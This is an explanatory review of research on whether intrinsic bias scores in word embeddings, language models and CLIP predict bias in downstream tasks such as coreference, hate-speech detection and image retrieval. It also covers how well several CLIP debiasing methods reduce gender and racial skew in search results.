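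Spanish required new word lists because the nouns for both science and art in the existing translation of WEAT were almost all grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings anyway. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues balanced the lists and added a name-based test for bias against migrants.

Combining the tasks, embedding methods, WEAT tests and accuracy measures gives 32 experiments. If WEAT reliably predicted bias in use, all of them would show a clear positive correlation.

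| Task and type of bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, English, gender | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | None |
| Hate speech, English, gender | None overall; for recall, positive when the embeddings were changed and negative when the text was | The same pattern, but stronger |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | None | Moderate negative correlation for precision |
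| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, only when the text was changed |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that positive correlations exist "only in very restricted settings", and they say the one for Spanish migrants is probably noise. They had expected coreference to show the clearest link, because the test sentences and WEAT both concern careers. Moving female words closer to career words directly helps a system connect "she" with "farmer". They suggest that fastText is less predictable because it builds words from fragments, so changing one word also affects others that share its fragments.

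Even before any alteration, English hate-speech detection with fastText had 10 points higher precision for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower for tweets targeting men.

These results are strong evidence against using WEAT as a general measure of bias. They are weaker evidence that associations have no effect on applications, because the three English tests measure associations between gender and careers, math and science, and it isn't obvious why a hate-speech detector would depend on those. The choice of words matters even for coreference. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reports strong correlations when WEAT uses the same words as the coreference test.

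Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to judge whether a method of reducing bias works. A developer can either search for a combination of word lists, embeddings and task in which the score predicts bias in use, or build the whole system and test it directly. They argue that building and testing the system may take no more work than the search. To make such testing easier, they call for more test sets that record which group each example concerns, and they released one with 10,000 hand-labeled tweets.

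### Nineteen contextual language models

Newer language models are contextual: a word's embedding depends on the sentence around it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected this added complexity, if anything, to further weaken the link between bias scores and bias in use. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested 19 contextual models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, for bias concerning gender, race and religion.

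They used three intrinsic measures. CEAT adapts WEAT to words in real sentences. ILPS measures how much naming a group raises the probability of a word such as "happy". StereoSet counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart.

For the extrinsic measures, Cao and colleagues trained the models further to detect toxic comments and hate speech, and counted false alarms on text that mentions each group. They also had models continue sentences from Wikipedia, and used other programs to rate the toxicity, sentiment and stereotyping of the continuations. For every measure, they calculated the variance in scores between groups. They then computed Pearson's correlation between the measures' variances across the models.

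The 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73 and averaged 0.01. Eleven were positive and 13 were negative. The five correlations for StereoSet ranged from −0.32 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues objected that earlier studies found weak links because they trained the models further. Half of the 24 correlations involve detectors that had such training, and half involve text the models generated without it. The average is about 0.01 in both halves, so further training can't fully explain the weak links.

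However, only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for generating text. With 12 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

Cao and colleagues looked for reasons for the mismatch and found several:

- **Different qualities.** CEAT compares pleasant with unpleasant words, while most of the tasks concerned toxicity. When they replaced its word lists with toxic and non-toxic words, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose and the ninth stayed the same. The one for gender in generated text went from 0.21 to 0.91, but many of the others were still not significant.
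- **Different groups.** StereoSet covers dozens of nationalities, whereas the generation test has four racial groups. Limiting both to the same four raised one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19 and another from −0.18 to 0.08, neither of them significant.
- **Flawed test data.** Some of the Wikipedia sentences about religion were themselves toxic or stereotyped. Filtering these out raised the correlation between CEAT and sentiment from −0.42 to 0.11.
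- **Settings.** GPT-2 continued five sentences about Islam 100 times each. Raising the "temperature", which makes the output more random, increased the share rated negative from 4.6 to 15.6 percent, although the model was the same.

The data used for the intrinsic score can matter just as much. Orgad and Belinkov measured how easily gender could be extracted from the representations of models trained to predict occupations. This measure accounted for 57 percent of the variation in one kind of task bias when they computed it on the occupation data, but only 2.5 percent when they computed it on coreference sentences.

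Cao and colleagues recommend choosing the measure closest to the application, and matching the intrinsic score to the application when no direct test is possible. They warn developers not to assume that a fairer language model will make the system built on it fair, though they don't rule out a link between the two.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five language models to predict occupations from biographies, then compared the resulting gaps between women and men with several intrinsic bias scores.

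Tan and Celis's version of WEAT, which uses the embedding of the tested word rather than that of the whole sentence, correlated strongly with bias in the task. CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of more and less stereotyped sentences, correlated less strongly. Delobelle and colleagues suspect that known flaws in its sentences are the reason.

Most of the correlations were negative. Delobelle and colleagues say this is expected because a higher score on the task means more bias. But a higher score on an association test normally means more bias too, so a strong negative correlation would mean that the models with worse intrinsic scores gave fairer results. With only five models, a correlation also has to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be significant.

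In the version of the paper published in 2022, Delobelle and colleagues added two measures of bias in coreference and concluded that there was "no tangible evidence" of a link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. Some intrinsic scores also change too much with the sentence template to reliably predict anything else. "There is the …" and "The … is there" contain the same words and should be equally neutral, but when the researchers used BERT's embedding of the whole sentence, bias scores from the two templates were barely related.

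Their advice is less absolute than that conclusion. They suggest combining intrinsic scores that don't directly use embeddings with the Tan and Celis version, which seems to track some kinds of task bias. They also suggest always testing the task itself.

### The same doubt about chat models

Later researchers have extended the view to models that people prompt. In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Lum, Anthis and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4. They first used a standard test, which gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. They then had the models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for English learners, all about people in the same 40 occupations, and counted the pronouns. The standard scores did not correlate significantly with the bias in these longer texts.

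In an earlier version, Lum and colleagues (2024) compared three sizes of the model Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased on all three standard tests, but in the longer texts it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons. Choosing a size at random each time would pick the least biased one in three of the nine on average.

Bias in each of the three kinds of text also largely failed to predict bias in the other two. This complicates the advice to test the application, because a developer can infer little about bias in customer profiles from a good result on bedtime stories.

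*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali stereotypes, reports that a model's stated agreement with a stereotype poorly predicts bias in the text it generates. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) raises similar doubt about predicting bias in decisions about people.

### Common features of the studies

All of these studies concern text, and none tests a paired image and text encoder such as CLIP. In the three studies that established the view, most task systems had a layer trained on new data between the pretrained representation and the result. The main exception was the text generation in Cao and colleagues' study.

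The three studies also compare different models, or altered versions of one model, so their weak correlations don't contradict the strong correlations that Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues found within single models.

Some researchers doubt that the older results apply to current systems. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) argues that the early work relied on static embeddings and tasks such as coreference, which are far from the decisions people now ask language models to make. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no significant transfer through further training, but reports that bias does transfer when users adapt a model by prompting alone.

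## Do the two scores measure separate things?

A correlation between two scores is most informative when researchers measure them independently. Scores that use the same words, pictures or groups will tend to agree whatever the model is like, so the strong correlations in zero-shot retrieval may overstate the link. Scores that use different ones may disagree even though bias does carry over, so the weak correlations in research on text may understate it. The matter is still unsettled, and *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) notes that the mixed results have made researchers doubt whether intrinsic measures are worthwhile at all.

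### Two scores from the same cosines

Image A is the image from the earlier SC-EAT example, and image B has different cosines with the same four words. Suppose people rate the two pleasant words 0.9 and 0.8, and the two unpleasant words 0.2 and 0.3. Each image retrieves its two closest words.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines with the pleasant words | 0.30, 0.28 | 0.24, 0.22 |
| Cosines with the unpleasant words | 0.20, 0.22 | 0.27, 0.25 |
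| SC-EAT | 1.7 | −1.4 |
| Two closest words | Both pleasant | Both unpleasant |
| Mean valence of those words | 0.85 | 0.25 |

With these cosines, image A must rank above image B on both scores, so the retrieval result adds no new information. A's pleasant cosines are all higher than its unpleasant ones, so its SC-EAT is positive and the pleasant words come at the top of its results. For B, the unpleasant cosines are all higher, so its SC-EAT is negative and it retrieves the unpleasant words.

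Both scores also stay the same when all the gaps between an image's cosines shrink in proportion, because neither the image's SC-EAT nor the set of words it retrieves changes.

The two scores can disagree when pleasant and unpleasant words are mixed in the ranking, because SC-EAT counts every attribute word while retrieval counts only the closest ones. Suppose image C has cosines of 0.30 and 0.10 with the pleasant words, and 0.24 and 0.25 with the unpleasant ones. Its SC-EAT is about −0.5, because the 0.10 lowers the pleasant average. But its two closest words are the pleasant one rated 0.9 and the unpleasant one rated 0.3, so its mean valence is 0.60, which is in the pleasant half of the scale.

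The two scores can differ more in the retrieval study by Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, where a face's SC-EAT is computed from 50 words and its mean valence from the 500 words closest to it, out of 20,000. The 50 are the most extreme words in the lexicon, and the 500 may include few of them. A face could be closer to "love" than to "murder" and still retrieve mostly words about hair and skin, which people rate near the middle of the scale.

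A piece of geometry shows what has to be true for the scores to agree anyway. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, rewrite the difference between an item's two average cosines, which is the top line of SC-EAT, as

$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} \cdot (\hat{a} - \hat{b})$$

â is the average of the pleasant words' embeddings, each scaled to length 1, and b̂ is the same average for the unpleasant words. The difference measures how far an image lies along a single direction, from the unpleasant average to the pleasant average, whereas retrieval uses the whole embedding. For the two scores to agree, the other 19,950 words must be arranged so that an image further along this direction is closer to pleasant words in general, including mildly pleasant ones.

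The arithmetic does not require such a layout, but the average ρ of 0.81 for faces that retrieve words suggests that the three models have it. This finding mainly concerns how consistently the models represent pleasantness, and it is weaker evidence that SC-EAT would predict anything measured with other materials.

The overlap is greater when words retrieve faces. To score a word's lean toward Black women, for example, Ghate and colleagues compare its cosine similarity to 840 faces of Black women with its similarity to 840 faces spread evenly over the six groups. Both sets apparently come from the same 6,000 faces that the search ranks. If so, up to 980 of the 1,000 Black women's faces are also used to compute the intrinsic score. Yet the average ρ is 0.78, slightly lower than the 0.81 for faces that retrieve words, where only 50 of 20,000 words overlap. If overlap were the main cause of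 the correlations, ρ would probably be higher when words retrieve faces, although the two experiments differ in other ways too.

Ghate and colleagues reply that ρ still differs widely between groups. This shows that the shared cosines don't fix ρ at one value, but ρ could vary in the same way even if the correlation came entirely from those cosines. If a group's phrases all have nearly the same SC-EAT score, incidental differences in wording will determine their order, and ρ will be low. Those differences matter little when the scores are widely spread. The variation in ρ between groups could therefore reflect how much SC-EAT scores differ within each group.

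A stricter test would use one set of words, templates and photographs to compute SC-EAT and a different set for retrieval. The two scores would then share only the model, so a ρ that stayed near 0.8 would be strong evidence that the model's bias carries into retrieval.

### Ranking images or ranking models

The two sides also correlate different things. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues correlate items within one group and one model, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues correlate whole sets of embeddings and Cao and colleagues correlate whole language models.

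A correlation within one group cannot show how that group fares compared with others. Suppose two groups each have three faces, with SC-EAT scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In one model, the faces of both groups retrieve words with mean valences of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. In a second model, one group's faces get those results, but the other group's get 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. ρ is 1 for each group in both models, but the gap in average valence between the groups is zero in the first model and 0.20 in the second.

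An average ρ of 0.83 therefore means that, for a typical group and model, items with lower intrinsic scores tend to have lower extrinsic scores. It does not mean that the models treat groups very differently, or that 83 percent of the bias carries over. Measuring how differently the groups fare requires each group's average results in their original units, such as points on the valence scale.

*Bias after Prompting* illustrates the difference between the strength of a correlation and the amount of bias. The researchers tested language models on coreference and scored each of 40 occupations by how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They calculated this score from the model's plain continuations, as the intrinsic measure, and again from its answers to a prompt that set out the task. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was at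 least 0.94 in all four models.

In Llama 3 70B, however, the average size of the bias fell from 21.96 percent to 9.88 percent when the researchers used a prompt without examples. The correlation did not reflect this improvement because the occupations that leaned male still leaned male, and in much the same proportions.

Developers want to know whether a model with a better score will give fairer results, and correlating whole models comes closer to testing this. A model with a better score can give less fair results even if every ρ within a model is high. Suppose that in one model a group's faces have an average SC-EAT of −0.2 and retrieve words with a mean valence of 0.40, while in another model they average −0.5 and retrieve words with a mean valence of 0.45. Within each model, faces with lower scores may reliably retrieve less pleasant words, but a developer who chose the model with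 the milder score would get less pleasant words for the group overall.

Comparing models also requires a score that means the same thing in each one. Schröder and colleagues prove that the simple difference between average cosines fails this requirement. Its maximum is the length of â − b̂, the distance between the pleasant and unpleasant averages, which varies between models. A model that puts pleasant and unpleasant words farther apart can therefore produce larger differences for any face.

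WEAT's effect size avoids this problem because it divides by the spread of the scores, which keeps it between −2 and 2 in every model. However, it can be zero even when individual items are clearly biased. For example, if each of two groups has one photograph that scores 0.1 and one that scores −0.1, the group averages are equal and the effect size is 0. Schröder and colleagues count this as a failure because all four photographs should be neutral and none is. Someone who only wants to know whether the groups fare equally on average could reasonably accept the zero, though half of the people in each group might still get unpleasant words.

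Unreliable scores make matters worse, because random error weakens a correlation. Under the usual assumption that the errors are independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where each R is the reliability of one score, meaning how well it correlates with itself when researchers repeat the measurement with equally good materials. If both reliabilities are 0.5, even a perfect link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias will appear as a correlation of only 0.5. Since Delobelle and colleagues found that a change of template can alter intrinsic scores a great deal, some of the weak correlations across models may come from poor measurement. That doesn't rescue the scores as a practical tool, since a developer has to work with the observed score, errors included.

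The formula also suggests why shared materials can raise the correlation between the two scores instead of lowering it. If an odd template pushes both scores in the same direction, their errors are no longer independent.

The study of 131 CLIP models by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues does treat each model as one data point, but it doesn't settle the dispute because it correlates intrinsic bias with performance on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. A model can perform well on those tasks whether or not its results are biased.

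### The same biographies, or different sentences

The effect of shared materials is easiest to see when researchers keep the models and the task fixed and change only the data behind the intrinsic score. Orgad and Belinkov did this in *Choose Your Lenses*, building on an earlier experiment. In that experiment, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained versions of the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They used four kinds of training data:

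- the original biographies
- a set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, which they made by removing biographies
- a set with equal numbers that they made by repeating biographies
- a set without first names and words such as "she" and "husband"

The intrinsic score comes from a small classifier, called a probe, trained to extract gender from each model's representations. The score is called "compression" because the better the probe predicts gender, the less space it takes to record everyone's gender. Unlike WEAT, compression measures whether information about gender is present, not whether the model connects gender with anything in particular.

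One of the extrinsic scores, the sufficiency gap, measures whether a predicted label is right equally often for women and men. If the system labels 100 women and 100 men as surgeons, for example, the same number in each group should actually be surgeons. Across models, the correlation between compression and this gap was about 0.75 (r² = 0.567).

When Orgad and Belinkov ran the probe on sentences from WinoBias, a coreference test, r² fell to 0.025. Across all nine extrinsic scores, r² ranged from 0.046 to 0.567 when the probe used the biographies and never exceeded 0.030 when it used WinoBias.

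Orgad and Belinkov conclude that an intrinsic score should use data close to the task. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants a good predictor, but the two scores may also correlate because they share data. The researchers ran the probe on the same test biographies they used to score the task, so any peculiarity of those biographies could affect both scores. Orgad and colleagues suggested that the shared dataset might be why compression did better than CEAT, which had an r² of no more than 0.08 with any extrinsic score on the biographies.

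Shared data can't be the whole explanation, because r² was only 0.046 for one of the nine scores even with the same biographies. Changing the dataset may also have changed what the probe predicted. In the earlier experiment, the probe predicted the gender of the person in a biography, but for WinoBias sentences it predicted the gender stereotypically associated with an occupation. If Orgad and Belinkov kept that procedure, the two probes differed in what they predicted as well as in the texts they used.

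The figure of 0.567 also applies only to models whose final layer, which turns the representation into a prediction, Orgad and colleagues had retrained on the original biographies. Before this retraining, r² was 0.202. Removing biographies to balance the training data had reduced bias in the results, but largely through the final layer, and much of the bias remained in the representation. One measure of bias, the correlation between an occupation's accuracy gap and its share of women, fell from 0.76 to 0.32 with the balanced data, then rose to 0.70 after they retrained the final layer. Compression therefore predicted the bias that appeared with a retrained final layer better than it predicted the models' bias before retraining.

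The data also include fewer independent points than they seem to. Orgad and colleagues trained each of four kinds of model ten times from different random starting points, so much of the correlation may come from differences between the four kinds.

The retrieval study is an extreme case of matching, since it uses the same portraits and the same lexicon for both scores. Its correlations might not hold if the intrinsic score came from portraits and the extrinsic score from holiday photographs, since Ramos and colleagues found that CLIP's bias varies between subsets of images.

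### Matching the words

Poor matching could also explain why Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found so little correlation with the standard word lists. Katô and Miyao's *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) revisits the English experiments using word lists taken from the test data.

For coreference, they took the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words that were unusually common in tweets with a given label, such as hateful tweets or tweets about women, and chose suitable ones by hand. They added a comparison between tweets in African American English and tweets that sounded White. They produced 45 versions of the embeddings by varying how strongly they altered them, which gave more than twice as many data points as the original study.

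| Task and type of bias | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The figures are Spearman's ρ and cover both word2vec and fastText. A second intrinsic score, computed by training a small classifier on the word lists, correlated moderately with coreference bias (0.56 to 0.67) when the words matched. Cao and colleagues had seen a similar but less consistent improvement when they used toxic words in CEAT.

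The coreference result shows that the original lack of correlation does not hold for WEAT in general. It doesn't show that measuring the right words is enough to produce a correlation, because Katô and Miyao used the matched lists to measure the embeddings and expanded versions of those lists to alter them. When they moved "physician" closer to "he", they directly changed both the WEAT score and the system's tendency to link the two words in a sentence. With the standard lists, they moved words about careers, math and the arts, which may have had little effect on the jobs in WinoBias. The correlation might be weaker among embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as the text they were trained on.

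For hate speech, Katô and Miyao suggest that the two scores may be fundamentally different. Coreference involves matching a pronoun to a job, and WEAT measures almost exactly that association. But a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a detector needs more than the closeness of single words.

The hate-speech results may still contain weak evidence of a link. If a model associates one group more closely with hateful words, a detector should flag more tweets linked to that group, catching more of the real hate speech among them (higher recall) but also raising more false alarms (lower precision). Katô and Miyao predicted the direction of each correlation from this reasoning and were disappointed by how small the correlations were. Yet with matched words, all eight WEAT correlations with precision and recall have the predicted sign. Only the 0.33 correlation for gender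 and recall with word2vec is statistically significant, and the eight are not independent. This is at most a hint of a weak link, but a single measure of accuracy could hide such a link because the effects on precision and recall partly cancel out.

Even for coreference, where the correlation is strong, WEAT cannot replace testing the system. When the matched WEAT score was zero, the coreference system still scored about 0.1 higher in F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) on stereotypical sentences than on the others. A correlation can be high even if the system is biased at every WEAT score, because it depends only on whether the WEAT score and the system's bias rise together.

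The remaining bias may come from the data used to train the system for the task. Orgad and colleagues point out that the standard training set for coreference has more male than female pronouns, and that its texts refer to men by their profession more often than they do women. A system trained on this data could learn to connect jobs with men even if its embeddings were neutral. Katô and Miyao warn that developers who relied on WEAT alone might underestimate the bias.

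## Does correcting the representation correct the retrieval results?

Researchers can test whether bias in the embeddings causes bias in the results, which a correlation alone can't show, by removing an association from the embeddings and changing nothing else. If that association causes the bias, the results should become less skewed. If the skew remains, either it has another source or the researchers removed the wrong thing.

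Researchers have run many such experiments on CLIP, though usually to improve the model rather than to settle this argument. They call the correction "debiasing". Most of the work concerns gender and uses queries that don't mention it. The experiments need to measure accuracy as well as skew, because a system that returned photographs at random would have almost no skew. One measure of accuracy is recall@5, here the share of queries for which the right image is among the top five.

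### Projecting out a direction

The simplest correction treats gender as one direction in the embedding space, such as the difference between the embeddings of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". If u is that direction scaled to length 1, the corrected version of an embedding x is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

The product x · u measures how far x lies along u, and the formula subtracts that much of u from x. The corrected embedding is at right angles to u, so it is equally similar to both phrases.

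The cosine similarity between a query and a photograph is the sum of a part from the gender direction and a part from everything else. Suppose that for the query "a photo of a doctor", the second part is 0.24 for both a photograph of a man and a photograph of a woman, while the gender direction adds 0.02 for the man and subtracts 0.02 for the woman. The man's photograph ranks first, with 0.26 against 0.22. Projecting out the gender direction leaves both photographs at 0.24, apart from a rescaling that affects them equally.

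To remove several directions at once, *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* makes the embeddings of phrases that name a group the columns of a matrix U, and multiplies the query's embedding by

$$P = I - U(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix. With a single column of length 1, this is the same as the first formula.

### Deleting the dimensions most tied to gender

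Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, searched COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of captioned everyday photographs. Their queries were the captions with gender removed, so "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". They used the original captions to label each photograph as showing only men, only women, or neither. Of the photographs in CLIP's top ten results on COCO that were labelled as showing only men or only women, about 64% showed men.

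Their correction, CLIP-clip, has four steps:

1. For each of the roughly 500 numbers in an image embedding, estimate how much it reveals about the gender label (its mutual information with the label).
2. Delete the 100 numbers that reveal the most.
3. Delete the numbers in the same positions from the text embeddings.
4. Rank the images by cosine similarity, using the numbers that remain.

Their bias score is the number of photographs of men minus the number of photographs of women, divided by their sum. On COCO it fell from 0.265 to 0.206, which means the share of men fell from 63 to 60 percent. On Flickr30K it fell from 0.359 to 0.295, or from 68 to 65 percent men. (The paper's figure of 6.4 in 10 is slightly higher than its score implies.) Recall@10 also fell by about two points, from 88.0 to 86.0 percent on COCO and from 93.6 to 91.3 percent on Flickr30K. Deleting 400 numbers instead of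 100 reduced Recall@10 on COCO to 34.2 percent.

These improvements are small, but the score defines fairness as an equal split, whatever the collection contains. If a collection has more photographs of men, a system with no information about gender will still return more men. In *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP and BLIP-2 on COCO and found that both the model and the make-up of the collection contribute to unfair results. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from the collection rather than the embeddings.

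Wang and colleagues also measured the representation more directly, using Google's image results for 100 occupations. For each occupation, they compared the average cosine similarity between its name and photographs of men with the average for photographs of women. CLIP-clip reduced the typical gap by 42 percent, from 0.0111 to 0.0064, although the gap grew for doctors and police officers. The bias score for search had fallen by only 18 to 24 percent. The two measurements used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the results may improve less than the representation.

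### Training a prompt against an adversary

Berg and colleagues leave CLIP's encoders unchanged and put two learned "tokens" in front of every query. These are embeddings that take the place of words but need not match any real word. Training works as follows:

1. The system computes the similarity of each face to queries such as "A photo of a smart person".
2. A second model, the adversary, tries to guess the person's gender from these similarity scores alone.
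3. The adversary learns to guess better, while the tokens change to make it guess worse.
4. The tokens also have to keep ordinary captions close to their photographs. Without this requirement, they could defeat the adversary by making every similarity score the same.

On FairFace, MaxSkew@1000 fell from 0.233 to 0.113, roughly equivalent to the more common gender's share of the top 1,000 results falling from 63 to 56 percent. Recall@5 on Flickr30K rose from 85.9 to 88.5 percent, but the fourth step involves extra training on Flickr30K captions, which on its own raised recall to 90.6 percent. Compared with that figure, debiasing lowered recall by about two points. Without the fourth step, skew fell further, to 0.073, but recall fell to 64.2 percent.

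The correction transfers unevenly. Tokens trained on UTKFace, a smaller set of faces, reduced gender skew on FairFace by only 8 percent. Tokens trained on FairFace to remove gender bias also reduced racial skew on that dataset by 40 percent, which Berg and colleagues find encouraging. But the figures match those of the version without the fourth step, which had lost a quarter of its recall, so racial skew may have fallen partly because the queries had lost some of their meaning.

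### Neutralizing only the neutral queries

Projection also removes gender from queries that specify it, such as the "female" in "a female doctor". Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a correction, *SANER*, that avoids this problem and needs no photographs labeled by group. They trained it on about 170,000 COCO image-caption pairs whose captions mention people.

1. They replace gendered words in a caption, so that "A woman is eating salad" becomes "A person is eating salad".
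2. A small added network adjusts CLIP's embedding of the neutral caption.
3. They write a female and a male version of the caption, and train the network to make the neutral caption equally similar to both.
4. Two further training goals keep the adjusted embeddings close to the originals and keep captions matched to their photographs.

The female and male captions serve the same purpose as the labeled faces in Berg and colleagues' method. Hirota and colleagues compared the methods on FairFace, using adjectives such as "clever", occupations such as "nurse" and activities such as "cooking". The table gives MaxSkew@1000 for gender.

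| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 |
| Learned tokens (Berg and colleagues) | 0.123 | 0.299 | 0.200 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 |

For occupations, SANER reduced the larger gender's share from roughly 70 to 58 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 65.4 to 65.2 percent. The learned tokens reduced the share much less for occupations and not at all for activities, probably because Berg and colleagues had trained them on only ten adjectives.

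SANER was less effective for other attributes. On the same adjectives, racial skew fell from 0.622 to 0.493, and age skew from 1.111 to 0.960.

Projection increased gender skew for occupations and raised their racial skew from 0.574 to 0.753. Removing group information can increase skew because the directions come from text, and photographs of men and women can differ in other ways. Suppose that, without the gender direction, a query scores 0.25 with a man's photograph and 0.22 with a woman's. If the gender direction adds 0.02 for the woman and subtracts 0.02 for the man, the woman leads by 0.24 to 0.23. Projection removes the gender direction's contribution, so the man leads by 0.25 to 0.22. The gap triples even though the query itself is now neutral between "man" and "woman".

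*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) addresses this mismatch by aligning the biases of images and text before removing them. Without the alignment step, the method removed less bias and weakened the match between images and captions more.

### Seven methods on the same photographs

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest recent test, reported in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*. They compared their method with six earlier ones and measured skew and recall on the same collections. They defined a group's fair share as its share of the collection, so a collection with more men does not by itself produce skew.

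Lian and colleagues use a more careful form of projection. GPT-5 rewrites the query for each group in several ways, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor". The method averages the embeddings for each group and removes the difference between the averages. The meaning of "doctor" largely cancels out in that difference. Older projection methods remove the phrases' own directions, and some of that meaning with them. The new method also leaves part of the gender component in place, using a formula that balances the remaining bias against the change to the embedding.

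The table shows MaxSkew@1000 and recall@5 for a large CLIP model. Skew is measured for gender on Flickr30K, and for gender and skin tone combined on COCO.

| Method | Flickr30K skew | Flickr30K recall | COCO skew | COCO recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 0.203 | 91.0% | 0.134 | 83.8% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7% | 0.099 | 76.1% |
| Learned tokens | 0.129 | 87.2% | 0.128 | 77.2% |
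| Older projection | 0.141 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 74.5% |
| Lian and colleagues | 0.118 | 90.4% | 0.101 | 81.1% |

On Flickr30K, the overrepresented gender initially took about 23 percent more places in the retrieval results than expected from its share of the collection. After the new correction, the excess fell to about 13 percent. CLIP-clip reduced skew just as much, so the new method's advantage is that it preserves accuracy.

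All seven methods reduced gender skew on Flickr30K, to between 0.117 and 0.143. They alter the embeddings in quite different ways, so this is good evidence that gender information in the embeddings causes a substantial part of the skew. The evidence from COCO is weaker, because three methods reduced skew there to about 0.10 while the other four left it close to the original 0.134.

Correcting only the images or only the text reduced skew on Flickr30K to about 0.13, while correcting both reduced it to 0.118. Correcting both probably works better because each correction leaves some gender information behind, which the other can offset.

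These experiments mainly measure how many places each group gets in the retrieval results, whereas the strong correlations that Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues found for faces concern how pleasant the retrieved words are. To test that result directly, researchers would remove the link between a group and unpleasant words, then check whether the words retrieved for that group's portraits become more pleasant.

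### Can debiasing merely hide the bias?

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue that debiasing mostly hides bias. They examined word embeddings from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected out the gender direction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which are also stereotyped as female.

To measure the remaining bias, they took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly female before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most strongly male. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels sorted the debiased embeddings into two groups, which matched the original leanings with 92.5 percent accuracy. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original leanings of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9 percent, compared with 98.3 percent before debiasing.

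Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program using such embeddings could learn from a company's past hiring decisions to prefer men. It could rely on stereotyped words in résumés, even if every word were equally close to "he" and "she".

Berg and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for not debiasing the embeddings directly. Their adversary receives only the similarity scores, so it can use only information that affects the ranking for its queries. This is a reasonable reply to Gonen and Goldberg, because in zero-shot retrieval, gender information does harm only if it affects which items the system returns or how it ranks them.

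Results in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) support this reply, although the researchers argue for more complete removal. They tested SFID, which takes the 100 numbers in an embedding that are most useful for predicting an attribute and replaces them with neutral averages. After SFID, a simple classifier still identified gender from FairFace embeddings 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 94.7 percent before. Zhao and colleagues' own method removes whole directions, and removing five lowered the classifier's accuracy to 67.7 percent.

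Yet the two methods had almost the same effect on searches of Flickr30K. Skew among the top 100 results fell from 0.172 to 0.074 with SFID and to 0.070 with the more thorough method. A classifier can weigh all 512 numbers in whatever way best reveals gender, while a query weighs them in only one way. SFID may have disrupted the gender information that queries use but left much of what a classifier can detect.

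The comparison is limited because the classifier used close-up faces while the searches used everyday photographs, and because the skew scores varied a lot between runs. On two other models, the more thorough method gave somewhat lower skew than SFID (0.118 against 0.141, and 0.186 against 0.203), but these differences are also small relative to the variation.

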